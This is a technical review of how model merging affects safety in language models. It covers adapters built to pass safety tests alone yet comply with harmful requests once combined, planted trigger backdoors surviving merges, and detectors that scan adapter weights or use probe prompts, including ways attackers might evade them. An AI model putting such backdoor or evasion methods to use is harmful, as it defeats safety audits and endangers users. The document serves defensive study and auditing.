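Safety training can teach a model more than one safety skill, and a merge may keep one and lose another. The clearest case is a pair of Gemma-3-1B-IT fine-tunes from Choudhary and colleagues. One was trained to refuse attack prompts, and the other to grade medical prompts on a four-step scale of harm. A hospital, for instance, might want a model with both skills.

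They merged the two fine-tunes with equal coefficients, using averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. DARE-TIES drops changes at random, as DARE does, and then applies TIES to the rest. They later repeated the experiment with a refusing fine-tune trained on much less data.

| Model | Correct grades | Attack prompts refused | Correct grades, matched data | Attack prompts refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
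| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusing fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

In the first experiment, all four merges kept nearly all of the refusals and lost nearly all of the grading. An audit that measured only refusals would have rated every merge a success. The average even answered more harmless prompts than the refusing fine-tune did, 81.0% against 73.8%.

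Guessing at random among four equally common grades would give about 25% correct. The merges scored well below that, so instead of guessing they probably often refused or answered in some other form, and the scoring counted any answer without the right grade as wrong. Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as a loss of recognition. The merges did fail for anyone who needs the grades, but the test can't show whether a model no longer recognizes degrees of harm or recognizes them and refuses anyway.

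They also looked for the attention heads that each fine-tune needed. These are small units that let a model draw on earlier words as it processes the current one. Of the model's 104 heads, the grading fine-tune needed 76 and the refusing one 63. Between 49% and 65% of the heads that grading needed were still necessary in the merged models, yet no merged model scored above 12.9% on grading. An auditor who checked only whether those heads were still in use would have badly overestimated how well the merged models could grade.

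### Does the larger update win?

Choudhary and colleagues ruled out the possibility that refusing beat grading because the two updates pushed the weights in opposite directions and the stronger one canceled the weaker. They measured the cosine of the angle between the updates, which is 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for a right angle. It was 0.011, so the updates were almost exactly at right angles and barely canceled each other.

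The updates differed greatly in length, however (the measure of size that the previous section used for adapters). In each layer the refusing update had a length between 0.84 and 1.41, and the grading update between 0.20 and 0.35, so the refusing one was four to five times as long. Because the two are nearly at right angles, the squared length of their average is roughly

$$\Big\lVert \tfrac12\tau_R + \tfrac12\tau_G \Big\rVert^2 \approx \tfrac14\Big(\lVert\tau_R\rVert^2 + \lVert\tau_G\rVert^2\Big)$$

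where $\tau_R$ is the refusing update and $\tau_G$ the grading update. If $\tau_R$ is 4.5 times as long, the grading update accounts for 1/(1 + 4.5²), or about 5%, of the total. The merged model has moved away from the base model almost entirely in the refusing direction.

The TIES result arose because TIES keeps the larger change when two fine-tunes push a weight in opposite directions, and the refusing fine-tune's change won 73.5% of these conflicts. SLERP matched averaging because mergekit uses a plain average when two sets of weights are this closely aligned.

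The account is less convincing for averaging, because equal coefficients halve both updates, whatever their lengths. Half of the long update may still have been enough to make the model refuse, while half of the short one may have been too little to make it grade. In that case, grading would have suffered even if the other parent had been an unchanged copy of the base model. One could test this by applying the grading update alone with a coefficient of 0.5 and checking whether the model can still grade.

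The two updates may have differed in size because the fine-tunes had seen very different amounts of data, almost 262,000 examples for refusing and about 9,000 for grading. Choudhary and colleagues therefore retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples and repeated every merge. The share of its weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. With averaging, SLERP and TIES, grading scores were still slightly lower than before, which suggests that the difference in update size hadn't caused the loss of grading ability.

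Only the DARE-TIES merge changed as the size account predicts. It gave the correct grade 20.0% of the time, up from 0.8%. But it refused only 29.2% of the attack prompts, about the same as the base model before either fine-tuning (28.7%), so it had lost most of both skills.

Choudhary and colleagues read the rerun as causal support for the size account, though they note that the new refusing model was also weaker on its own. This reading seems too generous. The large changes became rarer, but this doesn't show that the two updates ended up equally long, and three of the four methods gave no sign that a smaller refusing update helps grading. The researchers propose a cleaner test in which the original updates are rescaled to the same length before merging. They tried only equal coefficients, so a different balance might have kept more of both skills.

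The size account is still useful as a warning, because measuring the length of each update takes little work and shows which parent is likely to dominate under TIES. In this experiment the larger update taught refusals. If a large update for role-play or creative writing were merged with a small safety update, the same mechanism could remove the refusals, although none of these studies tested that directly.

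### Why the studies disagree

The position of the safety training in the merging formula explains some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues and Zhe and colleagues added updates to safety-trained base models. However small the coefficients, the base model's safety training remains in the sum at full strength, and the only danger is that an added update disturbs it. Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues merged updates into an untuned base model, so the safety training was part of the parents' updates and the coefficients scaled it down.

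This also suggests why Li and colleagues' merges did well. Both parents had some training to behave as assistants, so half of each may add up to roughly the full effect of that training. When a model is merged with an untuned one, the untuned parent contributes no safety training.

The range of coefficients tested also matters, because a single setting can make a dangerous component look harmless or a harmless one look dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that harmful-response rates on Llama and Qwen rose steadily as they increased the coefficient of the uncensored update. Testing only a coefficient of 0.2 would have shown a mild effect, although the effect at 1.0 was severe.

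Test sets differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate of 25.0% for their Mistral chat model on AdvBench, while Ma and colleagues measured 48% for theirs on HarmBench. The model versions and judges may also have differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. AdvBench is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of caution because most of its requests are openly harmful. A model that refuses nearly all of them could become much less cautious about subtler requests before its score changed. The near-zero rates for the Llama 2 merges are therefore good evidence about openly harmful requests but weak evidence about subtler ones.

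The choice of judge can change measured harm rates by more than merging does. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 flagged it. This rule matched their hand labels on 84 of 100 answers. Llama Guard 3 alone flagged too many answers, giving rates 10 to 40 points higher than the rule did. Hammoud and colleagues also used a Llama Guard model, so their absolute rates may be too high as well. Their main finding is more reliable, because a judge that flags too many answers does so for both parent and merged models.

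Perhaps the largest difference between the studies is which safety behavior they measured. Refusing is a coarse skill. The same kind of answer is right for thousands of different prompts, so a model can lose some precision and still refuse. Grading harm on a scale requires the right answer in the right form each time. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that a coarser skill can overwrite other skills that need graded judgment, such as content moderation and risk triage, just as easily. If ToxiGen does test recognition, the steep drop in Hu and colleagues' scores fits the same pattern.

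All of these results come from fixed lists of requests, and Ma and colleagues found that such lists overstate the safety of some merges. Models that refused the listed requests equally often differed widely in how well they resisted someone actively trying to get around the refusals.

Averages can also hide damage unrelated to refusals. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (2026) covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and reports that a merge can produce stretches of degenerate text even when overall performance appears to improve. Phrase-matching and content-based judges would probably give such text opposite scores.

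## Can components that each pass their tests combine into a harmful model?

They can. In two experiments from March and April 2026, components that refused most harmful requests when tested alone complied with most of them once combined. The researchers had built the components to do this. There is much less evidence on whether ordinary components from unrelated uploaders ever do the same by accident.

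### Two toy cases

Suppose that a model has a refusal score for harmful requests and refuses whenever the score is above 0.5. Someone adds two updates, A and B, with coefficients $a$ and $b$. In the threshold case, the base model scores 1.0 and each update at full strength lowers the score by 0.3:

$$\text{score} = 1 - 0.3a - 0.3b$$

With either A or B alone, the score is 0.7, so the model still refuses and each update passes. With both, the score is 0.4, and the model complies.

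In the interaction case, the score depends on the two coefficients jointly:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

When only one update is applied at full strength, $a + b - 1$ is 0 and the score stays at 1. When both are applied at full strength, $a + b - 1$ is 1 and the score drops to 0.

| Configuration | Threshold case | Interaction case |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.7 | 1 |
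| A and B together | 0.4 (complies) | 0 (complies) |
| A and B, each at half strength | 0.7 | 1 |
| A alone at double strength | 0.4 (complies) | 0 (complies) |

An auditor can handle the threshold case by recording the measured value for each update instead of only "pass". The two effects add up, so an auditor who recorded 0.7 for each update could have predicted 0.4 for the pair.

Better records don't help in the interaction case. Each update alone gives exactly the base model's score, so even a perfect test of each one, with unlimited prompts, would find no difference from the base model. The same pattern could occur in neural networks because they contain many units that output zero until their input passes a certain level. Two updates could each raise a unit's input part of the way, so that only the two together activate it.

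The last row of the table suggests testing each update at double strength, which exposes the problem in both toy cases. But this trick fails if the score is $1 - ab$, because then neither update has any effect alone, whatever its coefficient. Products like this arise wherever one layer feeds the next. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. If A adds $a$ to $w_1$ and B adds $b$ to $w_2$, the network multiplies its input by

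$$(w_2 + b)(w_1 + a) = w_2w_1 + w_2a + bw_1 + ab$$

Testing A alone can detect $w_2a$, and testing B alone can detect $bw_1$, but the term $ab$ exists only when both updates are present.

### Which toy case do real models resemble?

Refusals seem to have something like a threshold. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), researchers shifted the weights of safety-trained chat models in random directions and measured how often the shifted models complied with harmful requests. The models stayed as safe as before when the shifts were small, but further from the original weights their safety collapsed in a change "as steep as a step function". The researchers called the safe region a "safety basin" and found that larger models have wider ones.

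Suppose a basin has a sharp edge at distance $R$ from the base model in every direction, and two updates each have length $0.8R$, so each alone stays inside. If they point the same way, their sum has length $1.6R$. If they are at right angles, it has length $0.8\sqrt{2}R$, or about $1.13R$, which is still outside. Ten updates at right angles to one another would cross the edge even if each were only $0.4R$ long. Right angles may be the more realistic assumption, since the two updates that Choudhary and colleagues measured were almost exactly perpendicular.

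Real basins are unlikely to be this round. Fine-tuning doesn't move weights in random directions, and the edge may be much closer in some directions than in others. Also, when Ma and colleagues increased the coefficient of an "uncensored" update, harmful-response rates on Llama and Qwen rose steadily instead of jumping, perhaps because each request has its own threshold and a benchmark averages over hundreds of requests. An auditor can still estimate a base model's safety margin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses a score called VISAGE, which averages the margin over 100 random directions. But VISAGE describes the base model and doesn't measure how close a particular adapter comes to the edge.

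The interaction case is harder to rule out, but there is a mathematical condition under which it can't happen. Researchers call it weight disentanglement, a term from *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). As *Model Merging* (2026) explains it, each update changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task and leaves all other outputs alone. For inputs $x$ from A's task, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives the condition as

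$$f(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_A + \tau_B) = f(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_A)$$

where $f$ is the model's output. Adding B changes nothing about how the model does A's task. Harmful requests belong to neither task, so under the full condition the merged model would answer them exactly as the base model does.

The paper then assumes that the output changes linearly with the weights, which is roughly true for very small changes, so the effects of the two updates add up. If neither update changes the output for a harmful request, the pair can't change it either. This rules out the interaction case but not the threshold case.

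It is uncertain how well this assumption describes chat models merged at full strength. The 2023 paper found that an image model, CLIP, came close to disentanglement, but only in a small region around the base weights. Aharon and colleagues found that the separate effects of four public adapters on math scores added up almost exactly to the effect of the merge on Llama, but not on Mistral. On Mistral, a math adapter alone raised the score by 2.9 points and a general language adapter lowered it by 13.3, which predicts a loss of 10.4. The merge lost only 5.1, so the interaction helped in this case.

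### Adapters that passed alone and failed together

In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) tested pairs of adapters on three safety-trained models, Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. One adapter was for rewriting text in a different style and the other was for math, and each made the models better at its task. With either adapter alone, none of the models complied with any of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With both adapters, they complied with 80% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model and the judge.

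The reported compliance rate of zero is imprecise. All of Ding's AdvBench percentages are multiples of 1/56, which suggests a test set of 56 requests. A model that complies with none of 56 could still have a true compliance rate of about 5%. This doesn't affect the main result, because the jump is so large.

A broader audit would probably have missed the problem too. Each adapter's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 1.3 points of the base model's, and the models didn't start refusing harmless requests. Two tools that inspect an adapter's weights without running the model also failed to single these adapters out. One of them, PEFTGuard, had no adapters of this kind in its training data, so a retrained version might do better.

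To check whether the jump could be a general side effect of combining adapters, Ding also added an unrelated coding adapter to Llama3-8B, first alone and then together with each adapter from the pair. These rates are for HarmBench, which has harder requests than AdvBench.

| Llama3-8B with | Harmful-response rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 5.6% |
| Style adapter | 0.9% |
| Math adapter | 1.6% |
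| Coding adapter | 16.0% |
| Coding and style adapters | 16.4% |
| Coding and math adapters | 4.3% |
| Style and math adapters | 60.5% |

Neither adapter produced a jump when paired with the coding adapter, so the failure depended on this particular pair. The control used only one model and one unrelated adapter, but the difference between 16.4% and 60.5% is too large to be noise.

The coding adapter was the ordinary component in this experiment, yet on its own it nearly tripled the harmful-response rate, while the style and math adapters each lowered it. An auditor who ranked the three by their separate results would have rejected the coding adapter and approved the two that were dangerous together. The coding adapter also fails the disentanglement condition, since it changed answers unrelated to coding.

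Ding found similar results with sets of three and four adapters, which brought Llama3-8B to about 65%. The results don't include pairs from those sets, so an auditor can't assume that testing only pairs would expose a harmful set of three.

### Reading the second study as an auditor

The other experiment, by Li and colleagues, used full models. In its controls, described in the previous section, merges of unaltered parents stayed close to those parents. Li and colleagues also altered both parents in each of three model families, and the resulting merges complied with 71.9%, 81.0% and 85.4% of AdvBench requests.

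Li and colleagues write that the altered parents' own rates "remain consistently low and comparable to their original counterparts", but their figures support this for only half of the parents.

| Parent | Harmful-response rate, original | Harmful-response rate, altered | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 3.1% | 26.3% | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Tulu 2 | 8.1% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
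| Llama 3 chat | 1.0% | 23.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Tulu 3 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| Mistral chat | 25.0% | 23.1% | 64.1% | 48.1% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 21.9% | 26.2% | 64.1% | 49.7% |

The altered Llama 2 chat model complied with about 137 of the 520 requests, and the original with about 16. The altered Llama 3 chat model complied with about 121, and the original with about 5. Running the same test on each upload and on the model it was presented as would have flagged these two uploads and Tulu 2, including at least one parent in each of the two Llama merges.

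Comparing the safety scores of the altered models with those of the originals would not have caught the Mistral pair. The altered Mistral chat model was slightly safer than the original, and the difference for OpenChat is small enough to be chance. But their MMLU scores fell by 16.0 and 14.4 points. All six altered parents lost at least 5 points on MMLU, which has thousands of questions, so losses of this size are very unlikely to be noise. Li and colleagues call the loss of ability minimal, and a casual user might not notice it, but a direct comparison with the original models would reveal it.

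Each altered parent has to be compared with the original model rather than with a fixed pass mark. The unaltered Mistral chat model complies with a quarter of AdvBench requests, so if the pass mark were lenient enough for that model to pass, such as 30%, all six altered parents would pass too.

A comparison also requires an original. If an uploader presents an altered model as a new fine-tune, the nearest reference is the model it started from, and honest fine-tuning changes scores too. Ding's coding adapter would look suspicious by this standard. A large change justifies examining a component more closely, but it doesn't prove tampering. Ding's style and math adapters would have passed the comparison, so it can't be the only safeguard.

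Li and colleagues also varied the coefficient on the combined update, and the results resemble the threshold case. At coefficients up to 0.4 the effect was small, and the Llama 3 merge complied with about 20% of requests. The rate of harmful responses increased sharply at around 0.6 and reached about 81% at 1.0.

### Designed and accidental cases

Both experiments show that someone can design components that pass their tests separately but combine into a harmful model. They don't show how often unrelated components do this by chance. Ding's control doesn't measure that either, because every pair in it includes an adapter built for the experiment.

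Researchers do not seem to have documented a case where ordinary components that each refuse harmful requests accidentally produced a model that complies with them when combined. They also do not seem to have measured how often this happens among public adapters.

The few tests of ordinary pairs are reassuring but small. Zhe and colleagues merged ten pairs of Llama 2 fine-tunes at each of two sizes, 7 and 13 billion weights, and the average harmful-response rate was 0.0% at both. If they rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent, at most two of the 5,200 answers at each size were harmful. Li and colleagues tested three more merges with unaltered parents. With no failures in 23 merges, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, even if the merges were independent draws from what people actually merge. They aren't independent, because the ten pairs at each size reuse the same five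 fine-tunes.

Some accidental cases come close. In the Llama merge by Aharon and colleagues, plain addition lowered the math score with each new adapter, from 70.7% for the base model to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and 61.5%. Gradual loss like this could eventually cross a threshold. The same merge lowered coding scores by 18.3 points, while the code adapter alone lowered them by 3.0. Aharon and colleagues didn't test the other three adapters on coding alone, so the rest of the loss could have come from those adapters or from an interaction. Such tests are probably often missing in practice, since few people would think to test a medical adapter on code. None of the tests in this study measured refusals.

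Choudhary and colleagues merged a grading model with a refusing model, and the merged models lost most of the grading skill. This is another result that comes close to showing two safe models becoming unsafe, but it doesn't qualify because the grading parent refused almost nothing. They also found that each merged model depended on between four and eight attention heads that neither parent had needed. If that is right, studying the parents' internals wouldn't fully predict how the merged model works. However, the method finds only one of many possible sets of necessary heads, so some of the new ones may be artifacts.

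The threshold case seems more likely than the other toy case to happen by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals a little, as the coding adapter did, and several small losses could add up. Repeated fine-tuning is a rough parallel, though it differs from merging because each round starts from the result of the last. *SafeAnchor* (2026) adapted a Llama 2 chat model to three subject areas in turn, then tested it with harmful requests that included text designed to defeat refusals. The model refused 31.2% of them after ordinary LoRA training and 78.4% after training with a method that protects refusals. The gap suggests that how people train components could greatly affect how well refusals survive a series of updates.

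A harmful interaction is less likely to arise by accident. When two people train adapters separately, neither training run optimizes for a particular joint effect. Any interaction could be helpful, as the one on Mistral was, or it could weaken refusals, but there is no obvious reason for it to weaken them as strongly and reliably as in Ding's pairs.

Measuring how often merges produce harmful models would not be very difficult. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested merges from their pool of 958 public Llama adapters on 62 tasks and released their models and code. The tasks measure skills such as question answering, but someone could run refusal tests on merges of random pairs from the same pool. If 300 random pairs produced no harmful model, the true rate for pairs would probably be below 1%. However, the pool has 458,403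 possible pairs, so a 1% rate would still mean about 4,600 harmful models.

Such a survey would not cover combinations designed to be harmful. Someone who plans one doesn't have to wait for users to find it by chance. Ding points out that an uploader could present the adapters as a matching set or recommend in the model cards that people use them together. It therefore makes sense to start testing combinations with adapters that one source promotes for joint use.

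## Do hidden triggered behaviors survive merging, and can they be found beforehand?

Planted behaviors can survive merging, although averaging an affected model with enough clean ones often disables them. In two studies from 2026, detectors identified affected adapters with perfect accuracy in some tests. But the researchers had made all the adapters themselves, and neither team tested its detectors on a merged model.

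A hidden trigger is a pattern, often a particular phrase, that sets off a behavior someone has planted in a model. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The unsafe combinations in the previous section needed no trigger, so ordinary harmful requests exposed them once the components were combined. Such requests expose a triggered behavior only if one happens to contain the trigger.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests adapters that make a small Qwen model label each prompt as harmless or as an attempt to hijack an AI system. An adapter with no planted behavior and one with a planted behavior each labeled 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly. But when the trigger phrase came before the prompt, the adapter with the planted behavior labeled all 60 hijacking attempts in the test as harmless.

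An auditor can't try every phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows $10^{15}$ sequences of three, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

Researchers usually measure a planted behavior by the share of trigger-containing inputs that produce it. This report calls that share the trigger success rate. Papers often call it the attack success rate, but many also use that name for the harmful-response rate.

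### A planted behavior as an update of its own

Since 2024, researchers have found that planted behaviors can survive merging with clean models. *BadMerging* (2024) showed this in image classifiers. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a plain merge of a clean language model with an affected one inherited the planted behavior, much as merged models inherit other skills.

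Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, explain this by treating the planted behavior as an update of its own. Take two models fine-tuned for the same task, one clean and one affected. The planted change is the difference between their weights:

$$v = \theta_{\text{affected}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Adding $v$ to the clean model installs the behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior. In tests on image classifiers, the trigger success rate rose steeply as Pawlak and colleagues increased the coefficient of $v$, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

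Clean updates in the same merge can weaken the planted behavior. A second planted update often strengthened the first, especially when the two differed only in the random seed or in the trigger's position in the image.

Suppose that someone averages one affected model with four clean ones, so that every coefficient is 1/5. If $\tau_i$ is the update that model $i$ would have had without any planted behavior, the result is

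$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\tau_i + \frac{1}{5}v$$

The planted change is now a fifth of its original size. If it raised a weight by 0.0020 in the affected model, it raises that weight by 0.0004 in the merged one.

Averaging causes this dilution, and other ways of combining models may not. Adding updates with coefficients of 1 or stacking adapters at full strength keeps the planted change at full size. TIES in its original form can also do so, because it discards small changes before averaging. If the planted change is large in weights that the clean models barely altered, only the planted change enters the average for those weights.

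The behavior also doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion to the planted change. A classifier picks the label with the highest score. If the trigger adds 10 points to the wrong label and the right label normally leads by 3, the planted change at half size adds about 5 points, and the trigger still works every time. At a fifth of its size it adds about 2 points, and the trigger fails. The lead varies from one input to the next, so the success rate falls over a range of sizes instead of at a single cutoff.

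### Averaging as a remedy

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed using dilution to clean up affected models. They worked mostly with BERT, an older Google language model, and trained copies of it to label movie reviews as positive or negative. Five copies each had a different trigger that made it label positive reviews as negative.

Averaging an affected copy with a clean one cut the trigger success rate from between 82% and 100%, depending on the trigger, to between 35% and 66%. Averaging all five affected copies cut it further, to between 4% and 49%, because each trigger was planted in only one copy and averaging shrank each planted change to a fifth. Even a clean model scores between 4% and 41% on this test because it mislabels some of the altered reviews, so most of the triggers' effect was gone.

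They also averaged an affected copy with clean copies trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The ranges in this table cover the different choices of clean copy.

| Model tested | Size of planted change | Rare-word trigger | Added-sentence trigger | Synonym trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected copy alone | Full | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Average with one clean copy | 1/2 | 78.0–99.5% | 23.9–99.4% | 68.8–89.9% |
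| Average with two | 1/3 | 22.3–53.8% | 6.2–30.5% | 44.7–62.0% |
| Average with three | 1/4 | 13.1% | 5.1% | 36.9% |
| Clean copy alone | None | 8.6% | 3.8% | 21.5% |

Reducing the affected model's share of the merge to a half sometimes had almost no effect, while reducing it to a quarter almost completely disabled two of the three triggers. The choice of clean model also mattered. An equal average with the IMDB copy responded to the rare-word trigger 99.5% of the time, compared with 59.3% for an equal average with a clean copy trained on the same reviews as the affected model.

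The merged model also responded to the trigger far more often when the affected model had trained for nine passes over its data and the clean one for three. The average of these two models responded 67.3% of the time, well above the rate for any other pairing of training times. Longer training probably makes the planted change larger relative to the clean update, though Arora and colleagues did not report the sizes.

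Arora and colleagues' main result, an average cut of about 75% in trigger success, came from averaging six models, five of them affected by different triggers. Few people who merge models have six versions for the same job. The method also requires models trained for the same task, so it offers little to someone combining one math model with one coding model. Nearly all of the tests involved classifiers, including those on Llama 2 and Mistral, although the paper also reports cleaning up instruction-following models from a competition on detecting planted behaviors.

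### Triggers that resist dilution

Later work challenged the idea that merging alone removes planted behaviors. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one affected image classifier with nine clean ones, which reduced the planted change to a tenth of its size. A trigger with a fixed pattern then worked only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, but a trigger that exploits a weakness already in the base model still worked 27% of the time on one image dataset and 84% on another.

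Dilution has little effect on this second kind because the base model's weights enter the merge at full strength. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers work even when every model in the merge is clean, so an auditor who finds one in a merged model can't conclude that somebody planted it. When the researchers strengthened the planted change, success rates in the same ten-model average rose to 97% and almost 100%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the clean merge, so a normal accuracy test would have missed all of this.

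They also tried a defense in which the defender plants a simple trigger of their own, such as a white square, computes the resulting change $v$, and subtracts it during the merge, hoping it resembles the unknown one. The better of two versions lowered the trigger success rate from 27% to 17% on the first dataset and from 84% to 65% on the second, and reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Against the strengthened change, it only lowered the rate from 97% to 89% on one dataset and left it at almost 100% on the other. A trigger that still works 65% of the time is a serious problem, although Pawlak and colleagues call the defense effective against unknown threats.

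*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* proposes a more targeted remedy, which merges in another model made to conflict with the planted behavior. When the researchers swapped the roles of the clean and triggered examples in one experiment, the trigger success rate rose to 100% and accuracy on clean inputs dropped to 0%. The method can apparently erase whichever behavior the defender aims it at, so it depends on the defender being able to tell the planted behavior from the normal one.

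Pawlak and colleagues tested image models and leave open whether their findings apply to large language models. The classifier results of Arora and colleagues come from language models, but on a narrow task. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a planted behavior fades when people merge chat models with ordinary recipes. Until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on merging to dilute such a behavior.

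### Detecting an affected adapter from its weights

A scanner that reads only the weights doesn't need to guess the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) presents one for adapters. The hypothesis is that a planted behavior often links a simple trigger to a simple response, so it should show up in the weight update as one unusually strong direction.

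An update of rank $r$ changes its weight matrix along at most $r$ independent directions. Each direction has a strength, called its singular value. The scanner computes five statistics for an update:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of those shares, which is high when the strengths are even and low when a few directions dominate
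- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

A rank-4 update with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has an entropy of 1.39, and its largest singular value accounts for 25% of the sum. A rank-4 update with singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1 has an entropy of 1.07, and its largest accounts for 62.5%. The second update looks more suspicious by both measures.

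The scanner computes the five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer (the query, key, value and output projections), giving 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression combines these numbers, using fitted weights, into a score between 0 and 1, and the scanner flags the adapter if the score exceeds a cutoff. No single statistic was enough, and the most informative one differed between model families.

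Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). They trained each detector on 400 clean adapters and 100 affected ones, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

The test was easier than scanning a public site would be. The researchers made all of the adapters themselves, with the same rank and at the same layer. The affected test adapters had the same two triggers, planted at the same range of strengths, as those used to train the detectors. The clean test adapters were trained on four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters. Only the training runs were new, so the 100% result shows that the detector can classify retrained versions of adapters it was trained on.

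The researchers did not test an unseen poisoning method, and they assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who does could spread the planted change over more directions. This is worth taking seriously because the adapters in Ding's study got past two weight-scanning tools. The statistics may also suit blunt behaviors better than subtle ones. In some affected Llama adapters, the strongest direction pointed toward the planted output, words from the "HACK" family, which suggests the detector was picking up something real. This was hardly ever visible in the most weakly poisoned adapters, though the full detector still caught them.

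The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Zero false alarms in 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. Suppose the rate is 1%, one public adapter in 1,000 contains a planted behavior, and the detector catches every one. A scan of 100,000 adapters would then flag 100 affected adapters and about 1,000 clean ones, all of which would need a closer look.

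Setting up the scanner for a new base model also takes work, because the detector needs labeled clean and affected adapters for that model.

### Detecting it from update sizes

Lelle tested a simpler statistic on adapters that change 196 weight matrices throughout the model. The statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 update sizes, each adjusted for its matrix's dimensions. In the Qwen filter with 1.5 billion weights, all 30 affected adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones.

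Studies often summarize such results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen affected adapter scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Lelle repeated the test on two other base models.

| Base model | Clean and affected adapters | AUC, standard deviation of update sizes | AUC, mean update size |
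|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The statistic that worked perfectly on the first model was nearly useless on the other two. On the 7B model, none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The random seed used in training shifted the update sizes more than the planted behavior did. The best statistic caught 9 of the 19 affected adapters without flagging a clean one.

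Even on a single base model, a cutoff calibrated on rank-16 adapters failed at ranks 8 and 32. It missed all three affected rank-8 adapters and flagged all six rank-32 adapters, three of which were clean. Since an adapter's configuration file lists its rank, an auditor could use a separate cutoff for each rank.

Lelle set each cutoff at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of them could trigger a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four and being flagged. Clean adapters trained on other data or with other settings might trigger false alarms even more often.

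### Why the two studies disagree

The statistics that worked best in one study did poorly in the other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found update size to be one of their weakest individual statistics, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61, and relied more on how strongly one direction dominated. Lelle found that update size worked best on the 1.5B model, while direct measures of a dominant direction had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle rejects the idea of a dominant direction based on the data. This goes a little too far, since entropy measured on some of the matrices reached an AUC of 0.917, with the effect going the way the idea predicts.

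Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured attention matrices in one late layer, where separation was clearest. Lelle averaged over all layers and found the largest growth in the feed-forward matrices, which process each position in the text separately. To check whether those matrices caused the behavior, Lelle ran an affected adapter but replaced some of its internal values with those of a clean one. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix in four neighboring layers cut the trigger success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same to an attention matrix never brought it below 47%. A scanner that reads only attention matrices might therefore miss a behavior that sits mainly in the feed-forward ones.

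The planted behaviors also differed. Some of the adapters made by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues output a fixed word, while Lelle's gave a wrong answer that was normal for the task. So far, neither set of statistics is a general sign of planted behaviors.

### Detecting it with probe prompts

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on probe prompts. It places each of 21 short phrases in front of hijacking attempts and records how often the filter answers "harmless". It then computes the average rate over all phrases and the gap between that average and the highest rate for any one phrase. The gap is large when one phrase has an unusually strong effect.

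Planted behaviors often respond to phrases that resemble the trigger, so the method can work without the exact phrase. The main trigger cited a technical standard. When Lelle removed the trigger from the list but kept similar citations, both numbers still separated all 30 affected adapters from the four clean ones. With the similar citations removed too, the AUC fell to about 0.92, and the detector caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the number used. The planted behaviors in the missed adapters worked only some of the time.

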